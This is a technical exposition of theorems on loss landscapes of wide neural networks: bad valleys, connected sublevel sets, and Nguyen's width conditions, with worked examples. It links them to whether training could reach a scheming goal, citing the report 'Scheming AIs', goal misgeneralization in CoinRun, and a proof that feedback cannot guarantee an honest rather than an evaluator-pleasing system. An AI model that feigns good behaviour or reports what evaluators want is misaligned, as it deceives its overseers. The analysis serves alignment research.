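# No-bad-local-minima and connected sublevel set theorems for overparameterized networks

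## Loss landscapes and five claims that are easily confused

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training error, viewed as a surface over all possible settings of its parameters. Training moves the network across this surface in small steps, nearly always downhill. Since the late 2010s, mathematicians have proved several theorems about this surface for very wide networks. Under the conditions of these theorems, either the surface has no enclosed valleys that would trap a downhill path above the lowest error, or, more strongly, the points below any given error level form one connected region.

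The reachability constraint is the claim that training cannot produce a goal or mechanism unless small steps towards it each improve the training objective. If this is right, training would never produce a goal or mechanism that helps the network only once it is complete. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, states that the standard training method cannot hop to a high-reward goal and has to get there by tiny changes that each raise reward. The question here is whether theorems about wide networks remove this constraint, or show only that some low-loss solution can be reached and leave open which one.

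### Parameters, loss and small steps

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image, passes them through successive layers of units called neurons, and outputs numbers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*, and the number of neurons in a layer is its *width*. Each setting of all the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.

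The *training loss* measures how badly the network at that point fits its training data. A common choice is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. Zero loss then means a perfect fit, and the points with zero loss form the zero-loss set. A network is *overparameterized* when it has more parameters, or a wider layer, than an exact fit requires, though the threshold varies by theorem.

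The *gradient* lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient, computes the gradient afresh and repeats. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) saves work by estimating the gradient from a random batch of examples. In symbols, step k takes the parameters θ_k to

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − α_k · g_k,

where g_k is the gradient of the average loss on the batch and α_k is the step size. Only local information enters this formula. Nothing in it depends on what lies beyond the next hill.

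Gradient descent stops at any point where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a *local minimum*, meaning that no nearby point has lower loss. A local minimum is *bad* if the loss is lower somewhere else. The point may instead be a *saddle point*, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. By this definition of a local minimum, every interior point of a *plateau*, a region of constant loss, is one too.

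The remaining terms describe the landscape at a larger scale. The *sublevel set* at loss level c is the set of all parameter settings with loss at most c. If we flooded the landscape up to height c, this would be the area under water. The sublevel set is connected if a continuous path within it joins any two of its points, so that the water forms a single lake. Otherwise there are several lakes, and one in which the loss never comes close to the lowest value in the whole landscape is a *bad valley*, also called a "spurious valley" or "bad local valley". *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) counts a valley as spurious if it contains no global minimum, meaning a point of lowest loss. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) counts a valley as bad only if the loss inside it cannot come arbitrarily close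 to the lowest value. This second definition also suits losses such as cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, which a network can push towards zero without ever reaching it.

### The five claims

Someone who cites a theorem about benign landscapes may have any of the following in mind.

1. There are no bad local minima.
2. There is no bad valley, so a *descent path*, a continuous path along which the loss never rises, leads from every point towards the lowest loss.
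3. Every sublevel set is connected.
4. Gradient training reaches low loss in feasible time.
5. Gradient training reaches this low-loss solution and not that one.

Claims 1 to 3 describe the shape of the loss surface, independent of any training algorithm. Claim 4 is about an algorithm and its running time. Claim 5 is about *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training procedure to end at some low-loss solutions rather than others.

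### Which claims follow from which

Claim 3 implies claim 2 because connected sublevel sets rule out bad valleys. If every sublevel set is connected, each nonempty one has a single component, and that component contains the global minima. Venturi and colleagues point out that the absence of bad valleys is equivalent to the existence of a descent path from every starting point to a global minimum.

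A landscape with no bad valley can still have bad local minima. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one neuron and one training example, where the loss is (1 − vφ(w))² and the activation function is φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8. At v = 1, w = 1, the activation is zero and the loss is 1. Any small change in w makes φ negative and raises the loss above 1, while changing v alone has no effect. The point is therefore a local minimum, and it is a bad one because the loss is zero at v = −2, w = 3. A descent path still connects the two points. If v moves from 1 to −2 while w stays at 1, the loss stays at 1. If w then increases from 1 to 3, the loss falls steadily to 0. A similar path exists from every other point, so this landscape has infinitely many bad local minima but no bad valley. Gradient descent would not find the path, because the gradient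 is zero everywhere on the line w = 1.

Nguyen gives the same caution about the 2019 theorem on bad valleys, which rules out strict local minima (those lower than all nearby points) but not flat ones. Connected sublevel sets do not rule out flat ones either. For example, a bowl with a flat terrace on its side has a connected sublevel set at every height, but every point inside the terrace is a bad local minimum.

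The absence of bad local minima also does not rule out bad valleys. The function f(x) = (x⁴ + 3x²)/(x⁴ + 1) has only one local minimum, at x = 0, where f is 0. On either side, f rises to about 2.08 near x = ±1.18 and then decreases towards 1 without reaching it. A descent that starts at x = 3, where f is about 1.32, keeps moving right and never gets below 1. The outer slope is therefore a bad valley that contains no local minimum. Nguyen plots functions of this kind to illustrate that results about local minima alone cannot guarantee that a local search will succeed.

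The claims about shape do not imply claim 4, even when combined. Nguyen's paper plots a function whose sublevel sets are all connected, but on which gradient descent from a bad starting point moves away forever, with the function value approaching a limit above the minimum. Sun and colleagues describe a similar escape for the loss (xyz − 1)², which belongs to a three-layer network without activation functions. Along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k), the loss is 4 at k = 1, about 1.27 at k = 4 and about 1.002 at k = 100. It keeps falling but never drops below 1, although the minimum is zero. This loss has no bad local minima. It also has no bad valleys, by a theorem on linear networks of any depth that Venturi and colleagues proved and that *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support* (2021) restates. A descent path to the minimum therefore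 exists from every point on the escape route, even though the loss also falls all the way along the escape route itself.

Even when a loss landscape has no bad valleys, gradient descent can take too long to learn the target. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves that models called tree tensor networks have no bad valleys for any target they can represent. Those targets include parities, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Gradient descent cannot learn parities in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

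Landscape theorems still give some support to claim 4. Sun and colleagues conjecture that without bad basins the global minima are the main attractors, so training from a random start should succeed with high probability. They say that a gap remains between the theorems and this conjecture. Successful training does not imply that the landscape has no bad regions, since training can also succeed when the paths from typical starting points avoid them.

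### A worked example: L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

A landscape can have no bad valleys and still have disconnected sublevel sets, as a very small network shows. The network has one input x, two parameters a and b, and no activation function, so its output is abx. Its single training example has input 1 and target output 1. The squared loss is then L(a, b) = (ab − 1)², which Sun and colleagues also use as their toy example.

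The slope of L is 2b(ab − 1) in the a direction and 2a(ab − 1) in the b direction. Both slopes are zero only on the two branches of the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and at the origin, where L = 1. Along a = b = t, the loss is (t² − 1)², which at first falls as t moves away from zero. Along a = −b = t, the loss is (t² + 1)², which rises. The origin is therefore a saddle point, so the landscape has no bad local minimum.

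The sublevel set at 0.25 contains the points where ab lies between 0.5 and 1.5. There a and b must have the same sign, so the set has two pieces, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative. Any path between them has to pass through a point where ab = 0, and the loss there is 1. Claim 3 therefore fails, because the pieces stay separate at every level below 1. They meet at the saddle when the level reaches 1.

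Claim 2 nevertheless holds, because each lake contains one whole branch of the solution curve. For example, from (1, −1), where L = 4, raising b to 1 while holding a at 1 steadily reduces the loss to zero. Gradient descent from the same point does not follow this path. The two slopes are equal and opposite along the line a = −b, so the parameters stay on that line and shrink towards the saddle, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. Gradient descent started slightly off the line would escape the saddle.

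The two lakes contain networks that compute the same functions. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the product ab unchanged, so every network in one lake has a twin in the other. For example, (2, ½) and (−2, −½) lie in different lakes, but both networks return x for every input x. Larger networks have similar twins, because exchanging two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to another point in parameter space without changing its function. This is one reason why the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls a landscape with a single global minimum unrealistic. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) proves that when a two-layer network has no more hidden neurons than training examples, such twins can lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss set.

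### Equal training loss, different behaviour

Networks whose parameters are connected in parameter space can also behave differently. Suppose a network has two inputs and the output ax₁ + bx₂, and the two inputs are always equal in training. With the single example x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the correct answer 1, the loss is (a + b − 1)². This landscape is a straight trough, and claims 1 to 3 hold. Claim 4 also holds, because gradient descent with a sensible step size reaches the bottom quickly.

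The bottom of the trough is the line a + b = 1. At (1, 0) the output depends only on x₁, and at (0, 1) it depends only on x₂. A straight path of zero loss joins these two points, but on an input that never occurred in training, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. The starting point, not the shape of the landscape, determines which solution training reaches, because the gradient always changes a and b by equal amounts and so a − b keeps its initial value. Training from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), from (0.6, −0.4) at (1, 0), and from (−0.4, 0.6) at (0, 1).

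Training loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs on the training inputs, so two networks that agree on those inputs have the same loss, even if they differ elsewhere. A network's *off-training behaviour* is what it does on inputs that the training data do not cover, and overparameterization lets this behaviour vary widely. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, observe that overparameterized models can represent infinitely many functions that fit the data perfectly, and that generalization is a property of the function and not of the parameters that encode it.

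Learned goals belong under this heading. In the experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. (Training here maximizes reward instead of minimizing loss, but the same reasoning applies.) During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent often ran competently to the end and missed it. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" call for the same moves and earn the same reward on the training levels, so the two goals differ only in the behavior they lead to on other levels. Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels made the failure rarer, as one would expect, since the two goals then no longer always earn the same reward in training.

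That remedy needs training data on which the goals lead to different behaviour, and such data may not exist. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions about facts its developers cannot observe. The system might report what it believes, or it might predict what the human evaluators would mark as true. If the evaluations in training are always correct, both kinds of system can score perfectly, and the paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest one. The theorem concerns what the training score can guarantee, not how likely the dishonest outcome is, which again depends on implicit bias.

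There is some direct evidence that the selection follows a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different goal for each stage. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, a situation that the training had not constrained. A model that gives each object a single score predicted the agents' more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have, so the final training objective alone did not determine what the agents pursued. These were toy mazes and small networks, and the particular preferences may not carry over to other systems.

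The difference between claims 2 and 3 matters for the reachability constraint. Suppose some zero-loss networks have a particular goal. If there are no bad valleys, a descent path leads from any starting point to some zero-loss network, possibly one without the goal. If every sublevel set is connected, including the zero-loss set itself, the path can continue through that set to any other zero-loss network, including one with the goal. The loss never increases along this path, but it stays at zero within the zero-loss set, where its gradient is also zero. That part of the path fails the reachability constraint as defined above, which requires each step to improve the objective.

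## A hidden layer as wide as the data set: a descending path from every starting point

A network with one hidden layer has no bad valleys if that layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. Venturi and colleagues proved this for every continuous activation function and every loss that is convex in the network's outputs, such as squared error or cross-entropy. A loss is convex if, between any two sets of outputs, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those two points. Other authors extended the result to deeper networks under extra conditions, using the same fact about matrices.

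### Why N neurons are enough

Let N be the number of training examples. The feature matrix F has one row per example and one column per neuron in the hidden layer, and each entry is that neuron's output on that example. If the network has a single output with weight vector v, then its outputs on the N examples are Fv, a weighted sum of the columns of F.

The rank of F is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is N, weighted sums of the columns can produce any list of N numbers, including the list y of correct answers, so some v* satisfies Fv* = y. As the output weights move in a straight line from v to v*, the outputs move in a straight line to y. The loss is a convex function of the outputs and is lowest at y, so it never rises along this path. The width condition is needed because a matrix with fewer than N columns cannot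 have rank N.

If the rank of F is below N, the prover first raises it to N without changing the loss. At least one neuron is redundant, meaning that its column is a weighted sum of other columns. The prover shifts this neuron's output weight onto those other neurons, in proportions that keep every output unchanged, until it reaches zero. The neuron then has no effect on the output, so the prover can freely change its incoming weights until its column is not a weighted sum of the others. Each round of these steps raises the rank by one.

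### Three data points and three neurons

Suppose the inputs are x = 1, 2, 3, the correct answers are 1, −1, 1, and the network has three hidden neurons. Each neuron uses the ReLU activation, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. At the start, all three neurons compute ReLU(x), and their output weights are 1, 1 and −1. The loss is the mean squared error.

| Stage | Rows of F | Output weights | Outputs | Loss |
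|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 2, 3) | 4.33 |
| Output weights shifted | (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 3) | 4.33 |
| Two neurons changed | (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 3) | 4.33 |
| Halfway to the target | (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) | (1, −1.5, 2) | (1, 0.5, 2) | 1.08 |
| End | (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) | (1, −3, 4) | (1, −1, 1) | 0 |

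The rank rises from 1 to 3 in the third row, where the second neuron becomes ReLU(x − 1) and the third becomes ReLU(x − 2). The loss stays at 4.33 until then and falls only in the last part of the path.

The flat stretch allows more than one choice for the third neuron. If it becomes ReLU(x − 2.5) instead, F still has rank 3, and the output weights (1, −3, 8) also fit the data exactly. At x = 4, which is not in the training data, the network in the table returns 3 and this one returns 7.

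### Deeper networks

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks*, do not need any single layer to be wide. They take a deep network and link N hidden neurons, from whichever layers, directly to the output, each with its own weights. Their theorem concerns the cross-entropy loss and has three conditions:

- Every activation function is strictly increasing and analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. This excludes ReLU.
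- The N linked neurons all use a bounded function that tends to zero for very negative inputs, such as the sigmoid, or all use softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, with a further condition on the wiring.
- Each first-layer neuron sees a different input for each training example.

Such a network has infinitely many parameter settings with zero training error. Its loss has no bad valleys, no strict local minima above the lowest value, and no local maxima, though it can still have flat bad minima. This proof doesn't need the flat repair because, for analytic activations, the settings where F has rank below N have zero volume. Every valley therefore contains a point where F has full rank, and the straight-line move starts there.

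Nguyen's 2019 theorem covers fully connected networks with any convex loss and distinct training examples. One hidden layer must have at least N neurons, and the layers after it must get strictly narrower up to the output. The activation function must be strictly monotonic, take every real value, and not equal a finite weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of returning zero, meets all three requirements. Under these conditions, the loss has no bad valleys, and if another hidden layer follows the wide one, every valley extends infinitely far.

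When layers follow the wide one, the outputs are no longer a weighted sum of its columns, so Nguyen works backwards from the outputs. Because leaky ReLU has an inverse, once the later weight matrices have full rank, Nguyen can trace any desired outputs back to values that the layer just after the wide one should produce. Weights that produce those values exist because F has rank N, and they change continuously as the desired outputs move in a straight line to the target. ReLU has no inverse, and Nguyen's version for ReLU requires at least N neurons in every hidden layer.

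*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) allows any continuous activation function but reaches a weaker conclusion. It assumes a fully connected network of any depth, a convex loss, a last hidden layer with at least N neurons, and some input coordinate that takes a different value in every training example. The loss then has no bad basin. A basin is a closed and bounded set of points at which the loss is lower than at every nearby point outside the set, and it is bad if it contains no global minimum. A function with no bad basin can still have bad valleys, as (x⁴ + 3x²)/(x⁴ + 1) from the previous section does.

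The conclusion is weaker because of the method of proof. For certain smooth activations, Li and colleagues show that after an arbitrarily small nudge, a strictly decreasing path leads from any point towards the lowest loss. They then approximate an arbitrary continuous activation by smooth ones. Their proof shows that the absence of bad basins is preserved in the limit, but it does not show that the paths are. A second theorem lets the wide layer come earlier, provided that later layers never get wider and their activations are monotonic. Li and colleagues also construct a network with N − 1 neurons that has a bad strict minimum, so results this general require at least N neurons.

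They consider the width condition close to practice because ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and the widest layer of the image classifier VGG has about 3 million neurons. However, VGG is convolutional, and their theorems cover fully connected networks.

### Conditions that do not count examples

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2019), in *Spurious Valleys in One-hidden-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, the journal version of their 2018 paper, state the width condition in terms of an *intrinsic dimension* instead of N. This is the number of independent columns that hidden neurons can produce over all choices of incoming weights. It never exceeds N and can be much smaller. For example, with the activation z² and the inputs 1 and 2, a neuron with incoming weight w produces the column (w², 4w²), which is always a multiple of (1, 4). The intrinsic dimension is therefore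 1, and a single neuron is enough to rule out bad valleys, although the lowest loss may be above zero. For z² with n inputs, a width of n(n + 1)/2 is enough for any number of examples, and 2n + 1 is enough with squared loss and one output. At n = 100, these widths are 5,050 and 201 neurons.

Only polynomial activations have this advantage on unlimited data, because for any other activation the intrinsic dimension is infinite unless the data distribution is confined to finitely many points. For non-negative activations such as ReLU, softplus and the sigmoid, Venturi and colleagues prove that, with input dimension of at least two, for any width and any M, some data distribution gives the squared loss a bad valley, an open region of starting points from which every path to a global minimum must climb by at least M. This is consistent with the width-N theorem because such a distribution must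 contain more distinct inputs than the layer has neurons.

These distributions are worst cases. For ReLU-like activations, squared loss and one output, the same paper shows that if the width is of order 1/λ, up to logarithmic factors, a random starting point very probably has a descending path to within λ of the lowest possible loss.

Safran and Shamir (2015) also study random starts in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*. Their theorem holds for any depth and does not require N neurons. Suppose that some path leads from the start to a point of lower loss, though the loss may rise along the way. Suppose also that the start has a higher loss than a network that outputs zero everywhere, and that at each point of the path, some rescaling of the outputs would make the loss higher than at the start. Then a strictly decreasing path leads from the start to the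 same lower loss. To build it, they rescale the output weights at each point of the old path. A factor of zero gives a loss below the starting value and some larger factor gives one above it, so a factor in between gives the loss the new path needs at that point.

If the loss is strictly convex, a symmetric random start has a higher loss than the zero network with probability at least ½(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), where n is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer. For n = 10, this is 0.4995. The bound holds because, of any nonzero outputs and their negatives, at least one has a higher loss than zero output, and a symmetric start makes both equally likely. Safran and Shamir call such starts overwhelmingly likely in their introduction, but the bound they prove approaches only one half. The theorem also stops applying early in training, once the loss falls below that of the zero network, which is about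 2.30 for cross-entropy with ten classes.

They prove a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks by dividing parameter space into regions where every local minimum has the lowest loss in that region. If the N training inputs are linearly independent and the network has n hidden neurons, a random start lies in a region that contains a global minimum with probability at least 1 − N(¾)ⁿ. For 100 examples and 40 neurons, this bound is about 99.9%. They warn that SGD may still leave the region where it starts.

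### A constructed path and a followed one

The prover who builds the descent path knows the target outputs, solves equations for the final weights, and chooses when to hold some parameters fixed. Gradient descent does none of this. In the flat stretch of the worked example, the second neuron's output weight stays at 0 while its incoming weights change. At that point, the gradient is zero for the incoming weights and 8 for the output weight. Gradient descent would therefore change the output weight and leave the incoming weights fixed, which is the opposite of what the prover does.

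Gradient descent cannot reach zero loss from the starting point in the table. The first two neurons are identical, so every step changes both in the same way and they keep acting as one neuron. Two ReLU neurons cannot fit the answers 1, −1, 1. The negative answer requires one neuron with a negative output weight. The other neuron must supply both positive answers, so it is active at all three inputs, and its contribution there is a straight line. Subtracting a ReLU from a straight line leaves the middle output at or above the average of the outer two. At least one output is therefore off by 1 or more, and the loss cannot go below ⅓.

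Random initialization avoids exact copies, so this failure is a special case. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) describes a less fragile one. It studies gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and shows that the initialization confines the flow to a surface that may consist of separate pieces. For each hidden neuron, the squared length of its incoming weights minus the square of its output weight stays constant. If this difference starts negative, the output weight can never pass through zero, because the squared length would then have to be negative. A network in which every neuron starts this way with a positive output weight can never produce a negative output, even if the width-N theorem guarantees a descent path to a network that does. Nurisso and colleagues confirm in experiments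 that the global optimum can be out of reach. With random signs, however, the chance that all N output weights start positive is 2⁻ᴺ, which is tiny for a wide network.

None of the width-N theorems bounds the length of the path or the time an algorithm would need to follow it. A full-rank matrix can be nearly singular, and the output weights may then have to be very large. For example, if F has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), producing the outputs 0 and 1 requires output weights of −1,000 and 1,000. Venturi and colleagues state that their work is uninformative about how gradient descent performs when there are no spurious valleys.

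Nguyen and colleagues compared a version of the constructed route with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they linked 50,000 hidden neurons to the output, one for each training image. The links raised the training accuracy of three VGG networks with sigmoid activations from 10%, which is chance level, to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the improved landscape, but the links also give the gradient a shorter route to early layers, and the same networks with softplus activations reached 100% without them.

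They then trained the linked networks in two ways. The first, which was close to the last step of the proof, left the hidden layers at their random starting values and fitted only the output weights. The second used SGD to train all the weights. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but full SGD was more accurate on new images. The 13-layer VGG with softplus scored 61.4% when only the output weights were fitted and 81.9% after full SGD. For a DenseNet, another image classifier, the figures were 55.4% and 86.8%. The landscape was the same for both procedures, so the absence of bad valleys cannot explain the difference.

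## One neuron more than data points: all low-loss regions join

Even without bad valleys, low-loss networks can form several separate regions, and a descent path cannot cross from one to another. Nguyen proved in 2019 that for certain very wide networks, all parameter settings with loss below any given level form a single connected region. The proof required at least 2N neurons in the first hidden layer, where N is the number of training examples. In 2021, Nguyen lowered this to N + 1 and showed that N neurons are not always enough.

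The loss (ab − 1)² has two separate low-loss regions, one around (1, 1) and one around (−1, −1). Adding a second neuron joins them. The loss is then (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)². Suppose the first neuron starts at (1, 1) and the second is idle at (0, 0). Raising a₂ to 1 doesn't change the output, because b₂ is still 0. Lowering b₁ to 0 while raising b₂ to 1 at the same rate transfers the output to the second neuron. The first neuron is now idle, so a₁ can move from 1 to −1. Lowering b₁ to −1 and b₂ to 0 at the same rate then transfers the output back. The first neuron has reached (−1, −1), and the loss has stayed at zero throughout. The proof for wide networks repeats these steps many times.

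### The theorems and their conditions

Both theorems concern fully connected networks and share all their conditions except the width of the first layer:

- The first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons (2019) or N + 1 neurons (2021). After the second hidden layer, each layer is narrower than the one before it, up to and including the output.
- The activation function meets the three requirements of Nguyen's width-N theorem. Leaky ReLU qualifies, as does any other strictly monotonic, piecewise linear function onto the real numbers that has at least one bend.
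- No two training examples have the same input.
- The loss is convex in the outputs and includes no penalty on the size of the weights.

Under these conditions every sublevel set is connected. With squared loss, a path along which the loss never rises therefore connects any starting point to any chosen zero-loss network. Every connected piece of every level set, meaning the set of points with exactly a given loss, also extends infinitely far. For leaky ReLU, this is because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a large number, such as 1,000, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged.

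For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the 2021 theorem lowers the required width from 100,000 neurons to 50,001. Citations sometimes leave out the theorem's other conditions. For example, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), a study of straight low-loss paths between trained networks, mentions the single layer of N + 1 neurons but omits the narrowing layers and the restriction on activations. For deep networks with ordinary ReLU, Nguyen's 2019 paper requires 2N neurons in every hidden layer.

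Freeman and Bruna (2016) proved an earlier, approximate result in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*. They considered networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a loss averaged over the whole data distribution plus a weight penalty. They showed that any two networks with loss at most λ are joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a number ε. Their bound on ε shrinks like m^(−1/n), where m is the width and n the number of inputs. Halving the bound therefore takes 2ⁿ times as many neurons, or 1,024 times as many for ten inputs.

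Freeman and Bruna also argued that for any ReLU architecture, there is a data distribution that makes the set of zero-loss networks disconnected. Nguyen's theorems are compatible with this because they start from a fixed, finite training set and apply to networks whose width is then chosen to match it.

### Copying one network into another

The 2021 proof takes two networks with loss at most α, a source and a destination, and builds a path between them along which the loss never exceeds α. It first uses the flat repair from the previous section to bring the feature matrices of both first layers to rank N without changing the loss. It then numbers the neurons so that the first N columns of the destination's feature matrix are linearly independent.

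The prover then replaces the source's first-layer neurons with the destination's, one position at a time. The source has at least N + 1 columns of N numbers each, so at least one column is always a weighted sum of others. To replace neuron k, the prover makes four moves:

1. Pick a redundant neuron j and shift its output weights onto other neurons until its own are zero.
2. Change the incoming weights of j to those of k, so that both neurons compute the same thing.
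3. Transfer the output weights of k to j, which leaves k idle.
4. Change the incoming weights of k to those of neuron k in the destination.

None of these moves changes the network's outputs on the training data, and no neuron already in place has to be replaced again. The first N replaced neurons have independent columns, so while fewer than N are in place, at least one of the remaining neurons is redundant. Once N are in place, their columns span the whole space, and every remaining neuron is redundant. A layer of 2N neurons could hold N independent neurons from each network at once, but N + 1 neurons are enough because replacing them one at a time requires only one spare place.

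The two networks now share a first layer whose features have rank N. With only one hidden layer, they differ only in their output weights. Moving these weights in a straight line from the source's values to the destination's also moves the outputs in a straight line, so a convex loss never exceeds the higher of its values at the two endpoints. This version of the argument does not require inverting the activation function, so it also covers ReLU.

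For deeper networks, the proof uses the wide layer's features as training inputs for the layers above it. It continuously changes the weight matrices of those upper layers into the destination network's, while adjusting the weights just after the wide layer to keep the outputs fixed. The matrices must keep full rank along the way. This explains the condition on narrowing layers, because a continuous path of full-rank matrices joins any two full-rank matrices of the same non-square shape, but full-rank square matrices form two disconnected sets. Once the upper layers match, the outputs of both networks can move in straight lines to a common point of lower loss.

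### Two neurons that cannot change places

The two groups of square matrices differ in the sign of their determinant, a number that is zero exactly when the columns are linearly dependent. Swapping two columns flips its sign. Nguyen uses this fact to show that the zero-loss set can be disconnected when a hidden layer has N neurons or fewer.

Suppose a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)). The training set has two examples: input (1, 0) with correct output (1, 0), and input (0, 1) with correct output (0, 1). The first neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and the second ReLU(x₂), so the feature matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its determinant is 1. Swapping the neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, but the rows become (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the determinant becomes −1.

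The determinant must pass through zero along any continuous path from one network to the other. At that point the features of the two examples are linearly dependent, so the network's outputs on them are multiples of one another, unlike the correct outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any two outputs that are multiples of one another have a total squared error of at least 1, so the loss averaged over the two examples must rise to at least ½ somewhere on the path. The width-N theorem still holds here because each low-loss region reaches zero loss. Freeman and Bruna had described a similar obstruction for two hidden neurons, also with a loss of at least ½ along the path.

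Nguyen's general version requires that a perfect fit be possible, and also that the training set contain as many examples with linearly independent targets as there are hidden neurons. The network therefore needs at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. A ten-class classifier has ten outputs, so the theorem covers it only up to a width of ten. For such a classifier on CIFAR-10, neither the disconnection theorem nor the connection theorem applies at widths from 11 to 50,000.

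A third neuron makes the swap possible. The table lists each neuron's incoming weights before the arrow and its outgoing weights after it. The weights move in a straight line from each row to the next.

| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 1) | (0, 0) → (0, 0) |
| 1. Neuron 3 copies the inputs of neuron 2 | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 1) | (0, 1) → (0, 0) |
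| 2. Output moves from neuron 2 to neuron 3 | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 1) |
| 3. Neuron 2 copies the inputs of neuron 1 | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | (1, 0) → (0, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 1) |
| 4. Output moves from neuron 1 to neuron 2 | (1, 0) → (0, 0) | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 1) |
| 5. Neuron 1 copies the inputs of neuron 3 | (0, 1) → (0, 0) | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 1) |
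| 6. Output moves from neuron 3 to neuron 1 | (0, 1) → (0, 1) | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 0) |

In stages 1, 3 and 5, only an idle neuron changes. In stages 2, 4 and 6, outgoing weight moves between two neurons with the same incoming weights, while its total stays fixed. Halfway through stage 2, for example, neurons 2 and 3 both have outgoing weights (0, ½). Throughout, the network computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)) on every input, not only on the two training examples. The swap therefore works for any training set that this function fits, however large.

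### Connected sets that contain only one function

Joining reordered copies of one network takes much less width than joining all zero-loss networks. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) considers a network with smooth activations and just enough neurons to reach zero loss, whose zero-loss solution is unique up to the order of its neurons. If the network has one hidden layer of ten neurons, this solution has 10! = 3,628,800 isolated copies. Adding one neuron connects them all, regardless of the number of training examples. In deeper networks, one extra neuron per hidden layer is enough.

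All the networks in this joined set compute the same function. Şimşek and colleagues show that a two-layer network has no other zero-loss solutions, given suitable smooth activations and unlimited data covering the whole input space. The zero-loss set is then connected, and every network in it computes the same function.

*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) gives another such case by exact calculation. The network has one input, one output and a single layer of ReLU neurons without bias terms, so its graph is a straight line on each side of zero. When the data lie on both sides of zero and neither best-fitting slope is zero, the set of lowest-loss networks has two separate pieces at width 2 and is connected at width 3 and above, regardless of N. Least squares determines both slopes, so all networks in the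 set again compute the same function.

Connectedness matters for learned goals only if networks that fit the training data can still behave differently on other inputs. Under Nguyen's width condition, they can usually differ a great deal. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), a paper on sampling from the zero-loss set, points out that N examples impose at most N constraints on the parameters. A network with one output, 50,001 hidden neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image has about 154 million parameters, but fitting 50,000 examples exactly imposes only 50,000 equations. Some of the remaining freedom only rescales neurons, but much of it can change the network's outputs on other inputs.

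### Good and bad generalizers in one set

The training loss does not depend on inputs outside the training data, so the zero-loss set contains every network of the given architecture that fits the data exactly, however it behaves on other inputs. Under Nguyen's conditions, networks in this set that behave differently on new inputs therefore lie in one connected set.

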